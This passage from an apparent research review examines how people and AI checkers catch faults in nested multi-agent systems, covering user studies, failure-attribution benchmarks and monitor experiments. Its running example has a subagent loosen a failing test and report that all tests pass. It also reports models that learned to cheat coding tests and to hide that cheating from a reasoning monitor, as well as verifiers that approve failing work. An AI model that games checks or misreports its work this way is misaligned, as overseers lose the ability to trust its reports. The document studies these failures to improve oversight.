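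A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task whose checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, it is a problem for anyone overseeing an orchestrator, who may read dozens of accurate reports between bad ones.

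### Three ways to shorten a trace

Summaries are the obvious remedy for traces that are too long to read. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three kinds of summary, all linked to screenshots. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged finished answers. For each kind of summary, each person saw two wrong answers and one right one, and they could always open the full trace.

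| Summary | What it shows | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions, in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A written justification of the answer, with a brief account of the process | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of what the answer must satisfy, and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

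Each summary was tested on its own tasks, so some of the difference may be due to easier questions. Participants' explanations of their decisions are more informative than the ranking. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A flowchart can show an agent visiting the right site, opening the right page and doing the right sum, which gives people a reason to believe the answer even when one of the boxes hides a wrong date or an invented price.

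Dropping the process altogether caused a different problem. Some participants could not tell how the items on the specification's checklist were related, and they went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citation summary. They needed the process to understand the answer, even though a plausible process had misled them.

The researchers made the summaries by hand, based on the agent's account. If the agent claimed in the trace to have met a requirement, they ticked it, whether or not the claim was true. An orchestrator that summarises its subagents' final messages relies on their accounts in much the same way. In the billing case, a specification summary would have a tick beside "all tests pass". The summary would help only if its list of assumptions also included the fact that one test now accepted any amount above zero.

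### Faster checking, the same number of misses

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues attached the specification to the trace. Clicking a requirement or an assumption opened the relevant text and screenshot, with the key passage highlighted. Each requirement was marked with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Twelve new participants from a large technology firm each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the new interface for four answers and an ordinary trace for the other four. They had about five minutes per answer and could search the web freely.

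The results use Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when correctly rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
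| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

People who found an error found it about 41 seconds sooner with the new interface. If the times follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.65 means that the average user of the new interface was faster than about 74% of those with the ordinary trace. By the same reasoning, the average person who missed an error with the new interface was more confident in the answer than about 80% of those who missed one with the ordinary trace. For accuracy the figure is 57%, only slightly above the 50% that would mean no difference.

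All three intervals are wide. The intervals for accuracy and time include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect on either. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero, and that result comes from 22 judgments by at most twelve people.

Based on the published averages, participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with the ordinary trace and 11 of 24 with the new one, so the new interface did not help them catch more errors in this small sample. The whole gain in accuracy came from right answers, two of which participants had wrongly rejected when using the ordinary trace.

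The new interface may also have removed a useful warning. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted an answer averaged 5.0 for confidence when it was right and 3.6 when it was wrong, so doubt was a sign of possible error. With the new interface, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8, so people could not have relied on doubt to tell them which answers to check more closely.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text beside it, and missed errors elsewhere. Every participant thought that, on at least one task, the agent had not searched thoroughly enough, which is hard to verify from a record of where it did search. The null result is uncertain partly because many participants used the browser to do the task themselves. That may have reduced the difference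 between the two interfaces, and few people would do it every day.

### Involving people in the plan

Another remedy is to involve people earlier. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) expected editing an agent's plan to work like debugging and make people more critical of it. They divided 248 people recruited through Prolific into four groups. One group edited the plan, one approved or corrected each action as the agent carried it out, one did both and one did neither. All worked through six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Three of the agent's plans were correct and three were flawed.

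The researchers counted trust as well placed when someone trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. The score was about 0.50 in all four groups, which is what a person would score by trusting all six original plans without reading them. Scores on single tasks suggest that many people came close to doing so, as they ran from 0.75 to 0.97 on the correct plans and from 0.03 to 0.27 on the flawed ones.

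Editing helped in one case, where the plan put two currency trades into a single step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it skipped a trade. No one got this task right without editing the plan, and 10% to 13% of those who could edit it succeeded. But people also made the three correct plans worse by editing them, lowering their scores from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale.

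Supervising the actions worked somewhat better. In a travel task, the agent tended to pick an itinerary that did not match the request, and having people approve each step raised the success rate from 6% or less to only 22% or 23%. Across all six tasks, the agent succeeded 54% of the time without human involvement and 56% of the time with both kinds of involvement, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

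The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now so old that its error rates are only of historical interest. The finding that participants readily trusted a tidy plan is probably less dated. Involvement made them less confident and increased their mental workload, whereas the interface in the Magentic-UI study raised confidence. People did not clearly get better at judging what to trust in either experiment. This is a reason to be sceptical of plan approval as a safeguard in nested systems, such as when a Claude Code user approves a workflow script before it starts hundreds of subagents.

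### Supervising several agents at once

Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, studied developers who run several coding agents side by side. They first interviewed 14 experienced developers. Running three sessions at a time was most common, though one person used as many as 20 cloud sessions for small, separate problems. The developers lost track of which session was doing what, and sometimes failed to notice that an agent was waiting for an answer.

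ParallelPilot addresses these problems by using a language model to plan the work. The model reads the list of tasks, flags any that would change the same file or depend on each other, and proposes which agent should do what and in which order. The tool records each session, and a model summarises it. A dashboard shows a card for every task, which turns yellow and displays the agent's question when the agent needs the developer. ParallelPilot is partly a nested system because a model drafts the agents' assignments and reports on their progress, but the developer approves the plan and still talks to each agent directly.

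Sixteen people from a company's research and engineering staff tried ParallelPilot on two small software projects with six tasks each. They had 20 minutes per project, and used ParallelPilot for one and only GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant, for the other. Long and colleagues balanced the order across participants. With ParallelPilot, people completed 5.7 tasks on average instead of 4.2, and 63% more tasks per minute. At their busiest, they ran 3.3 agents instead of 2.3.

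Participants also found the agents much easier to follow. On a seven-point scale, the effort of tracking them fell from 4.6 to 2.8, and participants' sense of noticing when an agent had finished or needed them rose from 3.6 to 6.2. Their sense of control rose only from 3.9 to 4.3, and their success at redirecting agents from 3.9 to 4.1. Neither change was statistically significant. Nine participants saw no difference between the set-ups in how easy it was to verify output, while four found it easier with ParallelPilot and three with Copilot alone.

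Olsen and Wood break interaction time into parts, including choosing an agent and recalling what it was doing. A dashboard shortens these two parts, but it helps much less with deciding whether an agent's approach is right.

The 63% figure measures speed. The researchers confirmed that each task reported as complete matched a real change in the code, but they did not require participants to review that code, and they did not measure whether participants would have caught a fault in it. A billing repair with a weakened test could have counted as a completed task. Half the participants finished all six tasks without the tool, so they could not complete more with it.

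Some participants thought the convenience had drawbacks. One felt less inclined to "deeply inspect" the agents' work, and another described "giving up my internal representation" of it. Two said that checking on sessions by hand, though tedious, had helped them remember what each agent was doing. These remarks come from interviews after a short trial, but they match the out-of-the-loop problem known from older automation, and the effect would probably be stronger in sessions longer than 20 minutes.

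### The missing experiment on depth

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to vary how deeply agents are nested, or how many of them one person supervises, and measure how well that person catches errors. In the ParallelPilot study, participants chose how many agents to run, so the researchers did not control that number.

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports the nearest experiment, although its AI advisers did no work that needed supervising. People made predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, with advice from one, three or five simple AI models that were each right 70% of the time. Small panels improved accuracy over a single adviser, but larger ones brought no further improvement. People relied too much on the advisers when they largely agreed, while a single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform. This matters for orchestrators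 because an orchestrator that merges several reports into one message can easily leave out the dissenting one.

An experiment cited by Long and colleagues also comes close to a multi-layer system because it added an automated monitor to a coding agent. Of more than 100 developers, 94% failed to detect the agent's sabotage. Even when the monitor gave an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code, and some said they had not thought much about the alert. Adding a monitor that detects sabotage is evidently not enough if the person disregards its warning.

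*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes one scientist directing a nested system of a lead agent and several specialist agents through more than 50 hours of X-ray measurements. Between 59% and 68% of error corrections involved more than one participant, human or AI. These figures exclude errors that nobody caught, and the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether fewer layers would have helped.

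Designers have meanwhile assumed that layers help. *OrchVis* (2025), a design proposal, argues that the effort of coordinating agents directly grows at least in proportion to their number, so an orchestrator should condense their work into high-level summaries for the person in charge. This would plausibly save effort, but it is untested whether people would catch as many faults from the summaries, and the flowchart result gives some reason to doubt that they would.

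The existing experiments are good evidence that plausible errors often get past attentive people, but they are poor evidence of how often this would happen through three layers of agents. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies worked for a technology firm, had used agents before and knew that their job was to judge the answers. In the later two studies, half or more of the answers were wrong. These conditions should favour careful checking, yet participants still missed many errors. However, people in a one-hour session have little at stake, and someone responsible for a real billing system might check more carefully. Controlled research on oversight also relies mostly on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures, as Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) point out in *Human Oversight of Agentic Systems in Practice*.

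A better experiment could use recordings of a single job, such as the billing repair, with and without a planted fault. One group would see the finished work presented as the product of a single agent, another as the product of an orchestrator with three subagents, and a third as the product of the same arrangement with one more layer in between. The code and the fault would be the same for all three groups, so any difference in what people caught would come from the layers. A separate comparison could keep the number of layers fixed and raise the number of subagents from three to twelve.

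Half of each group would get only the top agent's report, and the other half would also get the list of changed lines from version control. If extra layers reduced detection only among people with the report alone, the cause would be information lost as reports passed up through the layers. If extra layers also made people with the full list miss more faults, attention would be the more likely cause, and better reporting alone would not fix it.

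The first possibility leads to a testable prediction. If each report has an 80% chance of passing on a sign of the fault, the sign survives two reports in a row 64% of the time and three 51%. Detection among people who see only the top report should fall at least that steeply. The researchers would also need to count how often people reject sound work, because a person who rejects everything catches every fault. They could also ask participants which agent caused the problem and at which step.

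Such an experiment would have to be much larger than those run so far. Distinguishing a detection rate of 60% from one of 45% at the usual statistical standards takes about 170 judgments of faulty work in each group. The Magentic-UI comparison had 24 per interface. If each person judged four faulty runs, each group would need at least 43 people, and in practice more, because judgments by the same person tend to be correlated.

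Realistic fault rates would make these experiments even harder to run. If one run in twenty were faulty, a participant would have to review 80 runs to encounter four faults, which would take nearly seven hours at five minutes a run. Planting more faults would shorten the session, but it would also keep participants alert, which a long series of sound reports does not.

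## Studies of recorded runs: whether faults can be found afterwards

Researchers can avoid the problem of rare faults by collecting only recordings of failed runs. Recordings also remove the time pressure, since an analyst can spend an afternoon on a run that took the agents ten minutes. But analysts can still miss a fault that is in the record, and an analyst who knows that a run failed may find faults that an overseer would have missed while the agents were working. Most of the recordings come from systems in which an orchestrator or manager directs other agents, so they are directly relevant to nested systems, although the tasks are benchmark questions and programming exercises.

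### What a trace contains and leaves out

A complete trace of the billing repair would include these steps:

1. The orchestrator asks the search subagent to find the function that calculates the charge.
2. The search subagent finds it and reports back.
3. The orchestrator asks the repair subagent to stop the double charge.
4. The repair subagent rewrites the function and gets switches to a cheaper plan wrong.
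5. The orchestrator asks the test subagent to get the suite passing.
6. The test subagent runs the suite, and one test fails because the charge is 35 euros instead of 20.
7. The test subagent edits the test to accept any amount above zero.
8. The test subagent runs the suite again and reports that all tests pass.
9. The orchestrator tells the person that the agents have fixed the double charge.

Many stored traces record less than this. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that Who&When, a widely used collection of failed runs, stores what each agent wrote but not the instructions and context it received. If a line in the rule file had prompted the edit at step 7, such a log would show the edit but not the rule. Chen and colleagues estimate that, from the agents' outputs alone, developers could not reliably find the cause of at least 21% of the failures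 in Who&When.

TraceElephant is a collection of 220 failures with full records of inputs, tool use and system configuration. An AI analyst working from the full record correctly identified the step that caused the failure in 30% of cases and the agent responsible in 66%. Without the inputs and configuration, those figures fell to 17% and 54%.

Some failures start outside the agents. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched the raw Who&When logs and found that in 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter had stopped the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the experimenters' script then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators nevertheless attributed 21 of the 25 failures to an agent other than the orchestrator, usually the web-browsing agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that it is sometimes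 wrong to blame an agent, for example when two agents had permission to change the same file or when an agent acted on out-of-date information. To tell such cases apart, the record has to show who acted, what state of the data they acted on and what authority they had.

*MAESTRO* (2026), which presents a test suite for multi-agent systems, reports that faulty runs also often finish without any hard error signal, as the billing repair would.

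### Which step was to blame

A failed run often contains several mistakes, so failure attribution needs a rule for which one to blame. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), who created the Who&When dataset, define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a run has several decisive errors, they blame the earliest.

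In the billing case, correcting step 4 would have produced the right charge. Correcting step 7 would probably have worked too, because an honest report of the failing test would have given the orchestrator a reason to send the repair back. Zhang and colleagues' rule therefore attributes the failure to the repair subagent at step 4, the earlier of the two. One could argue for step 3 instead if the orchestrator's task message left out what a customer on the cheaper plan should owe.

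Chen and colleagues instead place the fault at the point where failure became inevitable. If a later agent has the job of catching a mistake and misses it, they blame that agent. The test subagent had that job, so under their rule the fault is at step 7.

Both answers are defensible. The fix for step 4 would be to give the repair subagent better instructions, and the fix for step 7 would be to forbid edits to tests. Step 7 seems the more useful answer for oversight, because agents will keep making mistakes like the one at step 4, and the edit at step 7 removed the signal that would have exposed this one.

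The definitions also depend on what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, which a trace cannot show. The experts who labelled Who&When judged this by reading the traces. TraceElephant includes the original systems so that researchers can rerun them. When the AI analyst could restart a run from a suspected step, its accuracy in identifying the faulty step rose from 30.3% to 33.3%.

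### How often people and programs find the fault

MAST, the best-known early catalogue of failures, classifies faults by type rather than by where they occurred. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built it by reading more than 150 traces from five systems, and they present it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* It has 14 types of failure in three groups. In the April 2025 version, based on just over 200 traces, flaws in the specification or design made up 42% of failures, breakdowns between agents 37%, and missing or poor checks on the result 21%. The most common type was needless repetition of steps, at 17%. The NeurIPS version extends the collection to more than 1,600 traces.

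The three annotators needed practice even to agree on the type of fault. They scored only 0.24 on their first five traces on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. After they rewrote the definitions, they scored 0.92 and 0.84 on two new sets of five traces. The often-quoted figure of 0.88 is the average of those two scores, so it is based on ten traces and on annotators who had written the definitions together.

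A label such as "incorrect verification" fits the billing case but is not enough to identify what to repair. Wang and colleagues gave this label to 44 runs, whose faults had five kinds of origin, including wrong decisions, invented facts and garbled hand-overs. The percentages may also not apply to newer systems. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that some MAST types, such as lost conversation history and repeated steps, depend on a shared process and do not arise when each agent has its own context, while distortion of a task's scope becomes a more serious problem.

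Locating the fault takes people a long time. Who&When contains 184 failures from 127 systems, and its three expert annotators needed 84 hours to label them, or about 27 minutes per failure. Each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels, even though they knew that every run had failed. The runs averaged about 22 steps. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) also uses LongRCA, a collection whose traces average 156 steps. At the same pace per step, one of those traces would take over three hours to label.

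Zhang and colleagues therefore tested whether a language model could find the error. They tried showing GPT-4o the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time, and having it repeatedly choose the half that contained the error. Showing the whole log worked best for identifying the agent at fault, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Going step by step worked best for identifying the step where the error occurred, at 14.2%. On the longest logs, accuracy for the step fell to nearly zero with all three methods.

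By 2026, programs had become much better at naming the step at fault. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on Who&When, and its own method, EMFA, did best. EMFA first finds the step where the failure becomes visible, then works backwards through the information that fed into it. A language model marks where an error entered, where agents passed it on and where they corrected it. Another part of the program looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing. This leaves at most four steps, and the model judges for each one whether correcting it would have made the run succeed.

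The table compares results when the program does not know the right answer to the task, which is the usual situation outside a benchmark.

| Method | Hand-built system (58 runs): agent | Hand-built system: step | Automatically built teams (126 runs): agent | Automatically built teams: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Best of the three 2025 methods, Zhang and colleagues | 53.4% | 8.8% | 51.1% | 16.6% |
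| EMFA, Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

The 2025 methods did worse than random guessing at naming the faulty step in runs by automatically built teams. EMFA does far better with the same underlying model, GPT-4o, so the improvement comes from tracing how information moved between agents. But EMFA does not lead on every measure. Liao and colleagues report that CHIEF, another method from 2026, named the right agent in 68.8% of the runs by automatically built teams. Knowing the right agent helps someone overseeing a nested system, because they can read one subagent's working text instead of several. In the hand-built system, though, EMFA still names the wrong step about two times in three.

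Tracing hand-overs can also reduce the number of tokens the search uses. CoLFA starts from the final result and follows hand-overs and repeated pieces of text backwards, so the model reads only the steps that fed into the result. In four tests by Luo and colleagues on Who&When and LongRCA, CoLFA found the right step slightly more often than the best of ten earlier methods, while using 66% to 90% fewer tokens. The comparison did not include EMFA.

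Programs of this kind are more reliable across many runs than on a single run. In the hand-built system, all three 2025 methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault, although they were often wrong about individual runs. A company could use such totals to decide which subagent to improve first. The content-filter crashes are a reason for caution, because the labels used to confirm this result also attribute to the web-browsing agent many failures in which no agent wrote the final answer.

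### Why planted errors are easier to find

Some recent papers report much higher scores. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that named the right step in 90.9% of 6,257 failed runs from Who&When Pro, a newer collection. On the natural failures in TraceElephant, the same method was right only 27.1% of the time.

The errors in Who&When Pro were planted by adding an instruction to an agent's prompt at one step to make it go wrong, then letting the run continue. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, show that the planting itself leaves traces. They trained a simple word-counting program that scores each step separately, so it cannot check whether a step contradicts an earlier one. It still found the planted error in all 311 runs of an agent that plays text games, and in 95% of 3,276 runs of another agent. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found 59%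 of the errors in the text games.

In the text games, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the planted error. Language models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored nearly 100%, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps. The models had learned to detect where the reasoning stopped rather than to recognise a mistake. RecordRoute also relies on word and character counts, so similar cues probably account for much of its score on planted errors.

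*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends testing fault-finding methods against rules that ignore the content of a run, such as always naming the last step. In a fair test, a method should at least beat these rules. Always naming the last step would have found the planted error in 52% of runs in one of the two systems that Xu and Gao studied. Nobody planted the error in the billing case, so the results on natural failures are the better guide to it.

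Finding a fault may also help less with repairing it than one would hope. *Fine-MFA* (2026) tested whether a detailed diagnosis helped agents recover, using agents that work with both images and text. Recovery improved by 2.5 percentage points when the failure involved combining images and text, and fell by 0.6 points when the text alone was enough.

### Evidence that no agent acted on

Wang and colleagues asked whether anything in a failed run could have stopped the failure, as well as which step caused it. Their November 2026 study covers 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, 88 of them from Who&When. For each run, they recorded where the fault entered, how it spread, whether anything contradicted it, and how the agents responded.

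Faults entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through a run. In 37 of the 88 Who&When runs, the fault entered before the step that human annotators called decisive, often because a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption. In ten runs of automatically built teams, the manager passed on a garbled or different task, so the other agents never received the real question. Williamson's model describes this kind of loss at hand-overs.

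In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure. Agents acted on it in only seven of those runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. In one of these, a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. The failing test at step 6 of the billing repair is evidence of this kind.

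An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the faulty belief or data. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it, and the agents returned to the same loop.

That last result looks worse than it is because of how the study selects faults. It includes only failed runs and follows, in each one, the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure, so a fault that the agents had fully removed could hardly qualify. Agents in the sample did repair other errors, including some that human annotators had labelled decisive. The study therefore shows how uncorrected faults persist, but not how often agents correct their faults.

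The annotations need similar caution because Anthropic's model Claude made all of them, with a separate instance reading each trace. Wang and colleagues report no comparison with human annotators using the same scheme. In 59% of the Who&When runs, Claude placed the start of the fault within one step of the human label, though the two need not match because they mark different things. The count of content-filter crashes came from a plain text search, so it does not depend on Claude's judgement.

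Claude also judged which safeguards could have caught each fault. An independent judge that read the unused evidence could have caught it in 70 runs, and human review in 31, though human review was never the most direct remedy. Restoring a saved copy of the agent's state would have been enough in only 35, because in most of the others the agent would have restarted with the same bad plan or instructions. Nobody reran the systems with these safeguards in place. The systems also involved no people, so the low figure for human review in particular is a language model's opinion.

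Evidence in a trace is also easier to recognise afterwards. Claude read each trace in full, knowing that the run had failed. Wang and colleagues left out seven traces they considered too long for any person or model to read in one pass. An overseer following the run live would have seen the word "simulated" once, among many pages of ordinary output.

### How far to trust the reasoning text

Much of what analysts find in a trace comes from the reasoning a model writes before it acts. When Xu and Gao removed this reasoning from the text-game runs, the accuracy of three AI judges fell from just under 60% to between 11% and 15%. In the billing case, a line such as "this expected value is too strict, so I will relax it" would make step 7 easy to spot.

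A model's written reasoning can leave out what drove its behaviour. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models questions that included a hint to the answer. When the models used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning can also fail to match the action that follows it. This mismatch accounted for 14% of the failures in the April 2025 version of MAST.

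A model's recorded reasoning can reveal faults even when it is incomplete. OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, for example by ending a program before the tests could run. An AI monitor that read the reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. An admission in the reasoning is therefore strong evidence of a fault, but finding none does little to rule one out, especially if training has discouraged admissions.

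Both studies tested single models. In a nested system the reasoning is also harder to reach, because it stays in each subagent's working text.

### Finding a fault while the agents are still working

An overseer has to notice a fault before the outcome is known. Xu and Gao tested AI judges under similar conditions: each judge read a run one turn at a time and had to raise an alarm at the first faulty turn. On 55 natural failures, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each raised their first alarm at the right turn 54.5% of the time. But every run in the test contained a failure, so the scores do not measure how often the judges would interrupt runs without one.

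Intervening as soon as an agent makes an error is not always best, because agents often recover on their own. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined this in *When to Intervene?* using ReInBench, a set of 1,259 traces containing 1,403 errors. Two language models proposed the annotations, and three researchers checked every one. Each agent works alone in a browser or with desktop programs, so the traces do not cover nested systems.

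The agents recovered from 725 of the errors, or 52%. The rate was 55% in a set of mostly desktop tasks and 33% in web tasks. On the desktop set, it ranged from 46% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 66% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. The median recovery took two steps on the desktop set and three on the web, though a few took much longer, up to 78 steps. When an agent visibly recognised its error, it usually did so after about one step.

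These figures are a reason to wait briefly before stepping in. On the desktop set, an error has about a 55% chance of resolving itself when it first occurs. At least half of the recoveries happen within two steps, so an error that remains after two steps has at most about a 38% chance of resolving itself later. By the time a person has noticed an alert and worked out what the agent was doing, many of the easy errors will have resolved themselves. But waiting makes sense only while the agent's actions are reversible, such as when it is searching for the right function, and not when it is sending wrong invoices.

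Duan and colleagues also trained a program to predict, as soon as an error occurs, whether the agent will recover. The program identified 59% to 75% of the errors that would persist, depending on the model running the agent. About three in ten of its warnings were about errors that the agent went on to fix. The researchers did not test whether acting on the predictions would have helped.

The edit at step 7 would be a hard case for a policy of waiting. The test subagent has no reason to treat the edit as an error, and it finishes one step later. After that, only the orchestrator or the person could correct it, and both have been told that all tests pass.

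Seeing an agent correct itself also gives little reassurance. In ReInBench, agents completed 60% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18% when they recovered from only some, and 21% when they recovered from none.

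## Experiments in which agents manage or check other agents

A person with no time to read agents' traces could add another agent, either a checker that reviews the finished work or a manager that directs the other agents. Experiments from late 2025 and 2026 tried both. They study nested systems directly, but nearly all of them score the finished work and have no person overseeing the agents. They are therefore better evidence on whether an extra agent improves results than on whether it reduces a human overseer's workload.

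### Checkers that approve failing work

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides programming and data tasks among three agents and uses operating-system permissions to keep their roles separate. A planner reads the full requirements but cannot touch the code. An executor edits the code but sees only a short brief and the planner's messages. A verifier reads the requirements and the executor's evidence, then passes or fails the work but cannot change it. A script also grades every submission, so each verdict can be compared with the correct answer.

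When verifiers gave a verdict on submissions that failed the script's checks, they approved 49% of them. The rate was 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 60% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 77% for Gemini-3 Flash. These are all small models, so larger ones may well do better. Verifiers rejected sound work less than 19% of the time. Many runs ended without a verdict, and counting those as non-approvals lowers the 49% to 22%.

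In the 384 false approvals that Kim and colleagues inspected, verifiers often approved the work without looking at the executor's evidence, or repeated the executor's claim to have finished without comparing it with the requirements. In the billing case, a verifier that repeated the executor's claim would tell the person again that all tests pass, without having checked.

A bad verifier can also do harm. On 155 tasks where every agent ran on Gemini-3 Flash, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points, apparently because verifiers had redirected or overwritten work that would otherwise have passed. Gemini-3 Flash had the worst record as a verifier, though, so the same test with a better model might show a gain from using one.

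### Why a checker may share the worker's errors

A checker built on the same model as the worker has a further weakness. Suppose a worker gets 10% of its jobs wrong, and a checker misses 20% of faults when the faults come from many different sources. It may miss far more of the faults made by a copy of itself, say 60%, because whatever led the model to make an error can also make the error look right when the model reads it. The share of jobs that are both wrong and approved is then:

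Independent misses: 10% × 20% = 2%

Correlated misses: 10% × 60% = 6%

The 60% is only an illustration, but the gap between the two lines is easy to overlook. A company that tested its checker on planted faults would measure a miss rate of about 20% and expect 2% of jobs to slip through. In the billing case, if a model treats loosening a strict test as ordinary maintenance, a second copy reviewing the edit probably won't flag it.

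There is plenty of evidence that copies of a model make similar choices. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents that started work on a game at the same time each created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, over half built a ray tracer (a program that draws images by following rays of light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another. In one run, agents sharing a job queue flooded it with 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. These results concern choices, so they are only indirect evidence about missed faults. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different contexts and run on different models.

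Giving the checker a fresh context removes some of the overlap between its errors and the worker's. If the worker erred because its context had become cluttered, a new copy of the model starts without the clutter. A fresh context does not help with errors that come from training.

An alternative is to use another company's model as the checker, but there is little evidence so far that this helps. Kim and colleagues tried all 27 ways of assigning three companies' models to the roles of planner, executor and verifier. A Google planner with an Anthropic executor and verifier passed 26.7% of tasks, while an all-Anthropic team passed 22.7% and cost about twice as much. But the mixed team's executor and verifier ran on the same model, so the gain cannot have come from an independent check. The rankings also changed a lot when the researchers repeated the runs.

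Developers still use checkers from the same model family as the agents being checked. Anthropic, for example, used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for cheating in about 1,600 transcripts of research agents that were themselves Claude models. This is a sensible way to search more text than people could read, and any transcript the checker flags is worth reading. But when a same-family checker doesn't flag a transcript, that is weaker evidence that the agent didn't cheat than it would be from an unrelated checker. Bisconti and colleagues recommend diverse oversight signals and a clear separation of authority between supervising agents.

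### An agent as the boss

A manager agent has a broader job than a checker because it also decides who does what. An early benchmark suggests that more active management can reduce how much gets done. In *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025) put GPT-5 in charge of 20 simulated business projects, such as a marketing campaign and a contract negotiation, staffed by AI workers and simulated people. An active manager reasoned about each step and could inspect work, split up tasks, reassign them and send messages. A hands-off manager gave every task to the most suitable worker at the start and then did not intervene. A third manager acted at random.

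| Manager | Goal achievement (0 to 1) | Adherence to constraints (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Active | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Hands-off | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Masters and colleagues conclude that managerial interventions can be actively detrimental. The results support this for goal achievement, but the active manager met more of the constraints, which are closer to an overseer's concerns. This manager was also slow, taking 46.9 hours on average, because steps that depended on people delayed later steps. GPT-5 is now well behind the best models, so these scores are a baseline for newer managers.

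In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had a Claude agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius gave away too much, so for the second phase they added a chief executive agent, Seymour Cash, built on the same model. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back to it.

Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, each of which gave up all the revenue from a sale. Someone who tracked only discounts would have thought the new manager was working very well. Cash denied more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many, roughly 89% of the total.

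The shop did start to make money, though Anthropic says this may have been in spite of Cash. The company thinks procedures helped more than Cash did, especially making Claudius look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. An agent for custom merchandise also did well, which Anthropic attributes partly to its clearly separate role. Newer models and better tools arrived in the same phase, and there was no second shop for comparison, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

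The manager, Cash, also needed supervision because it shared many of Claudius's blind spots. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price set in advance, both agents were ready to sign. A staff member had to point out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The two agents also sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

### Forty-five agents and a forum

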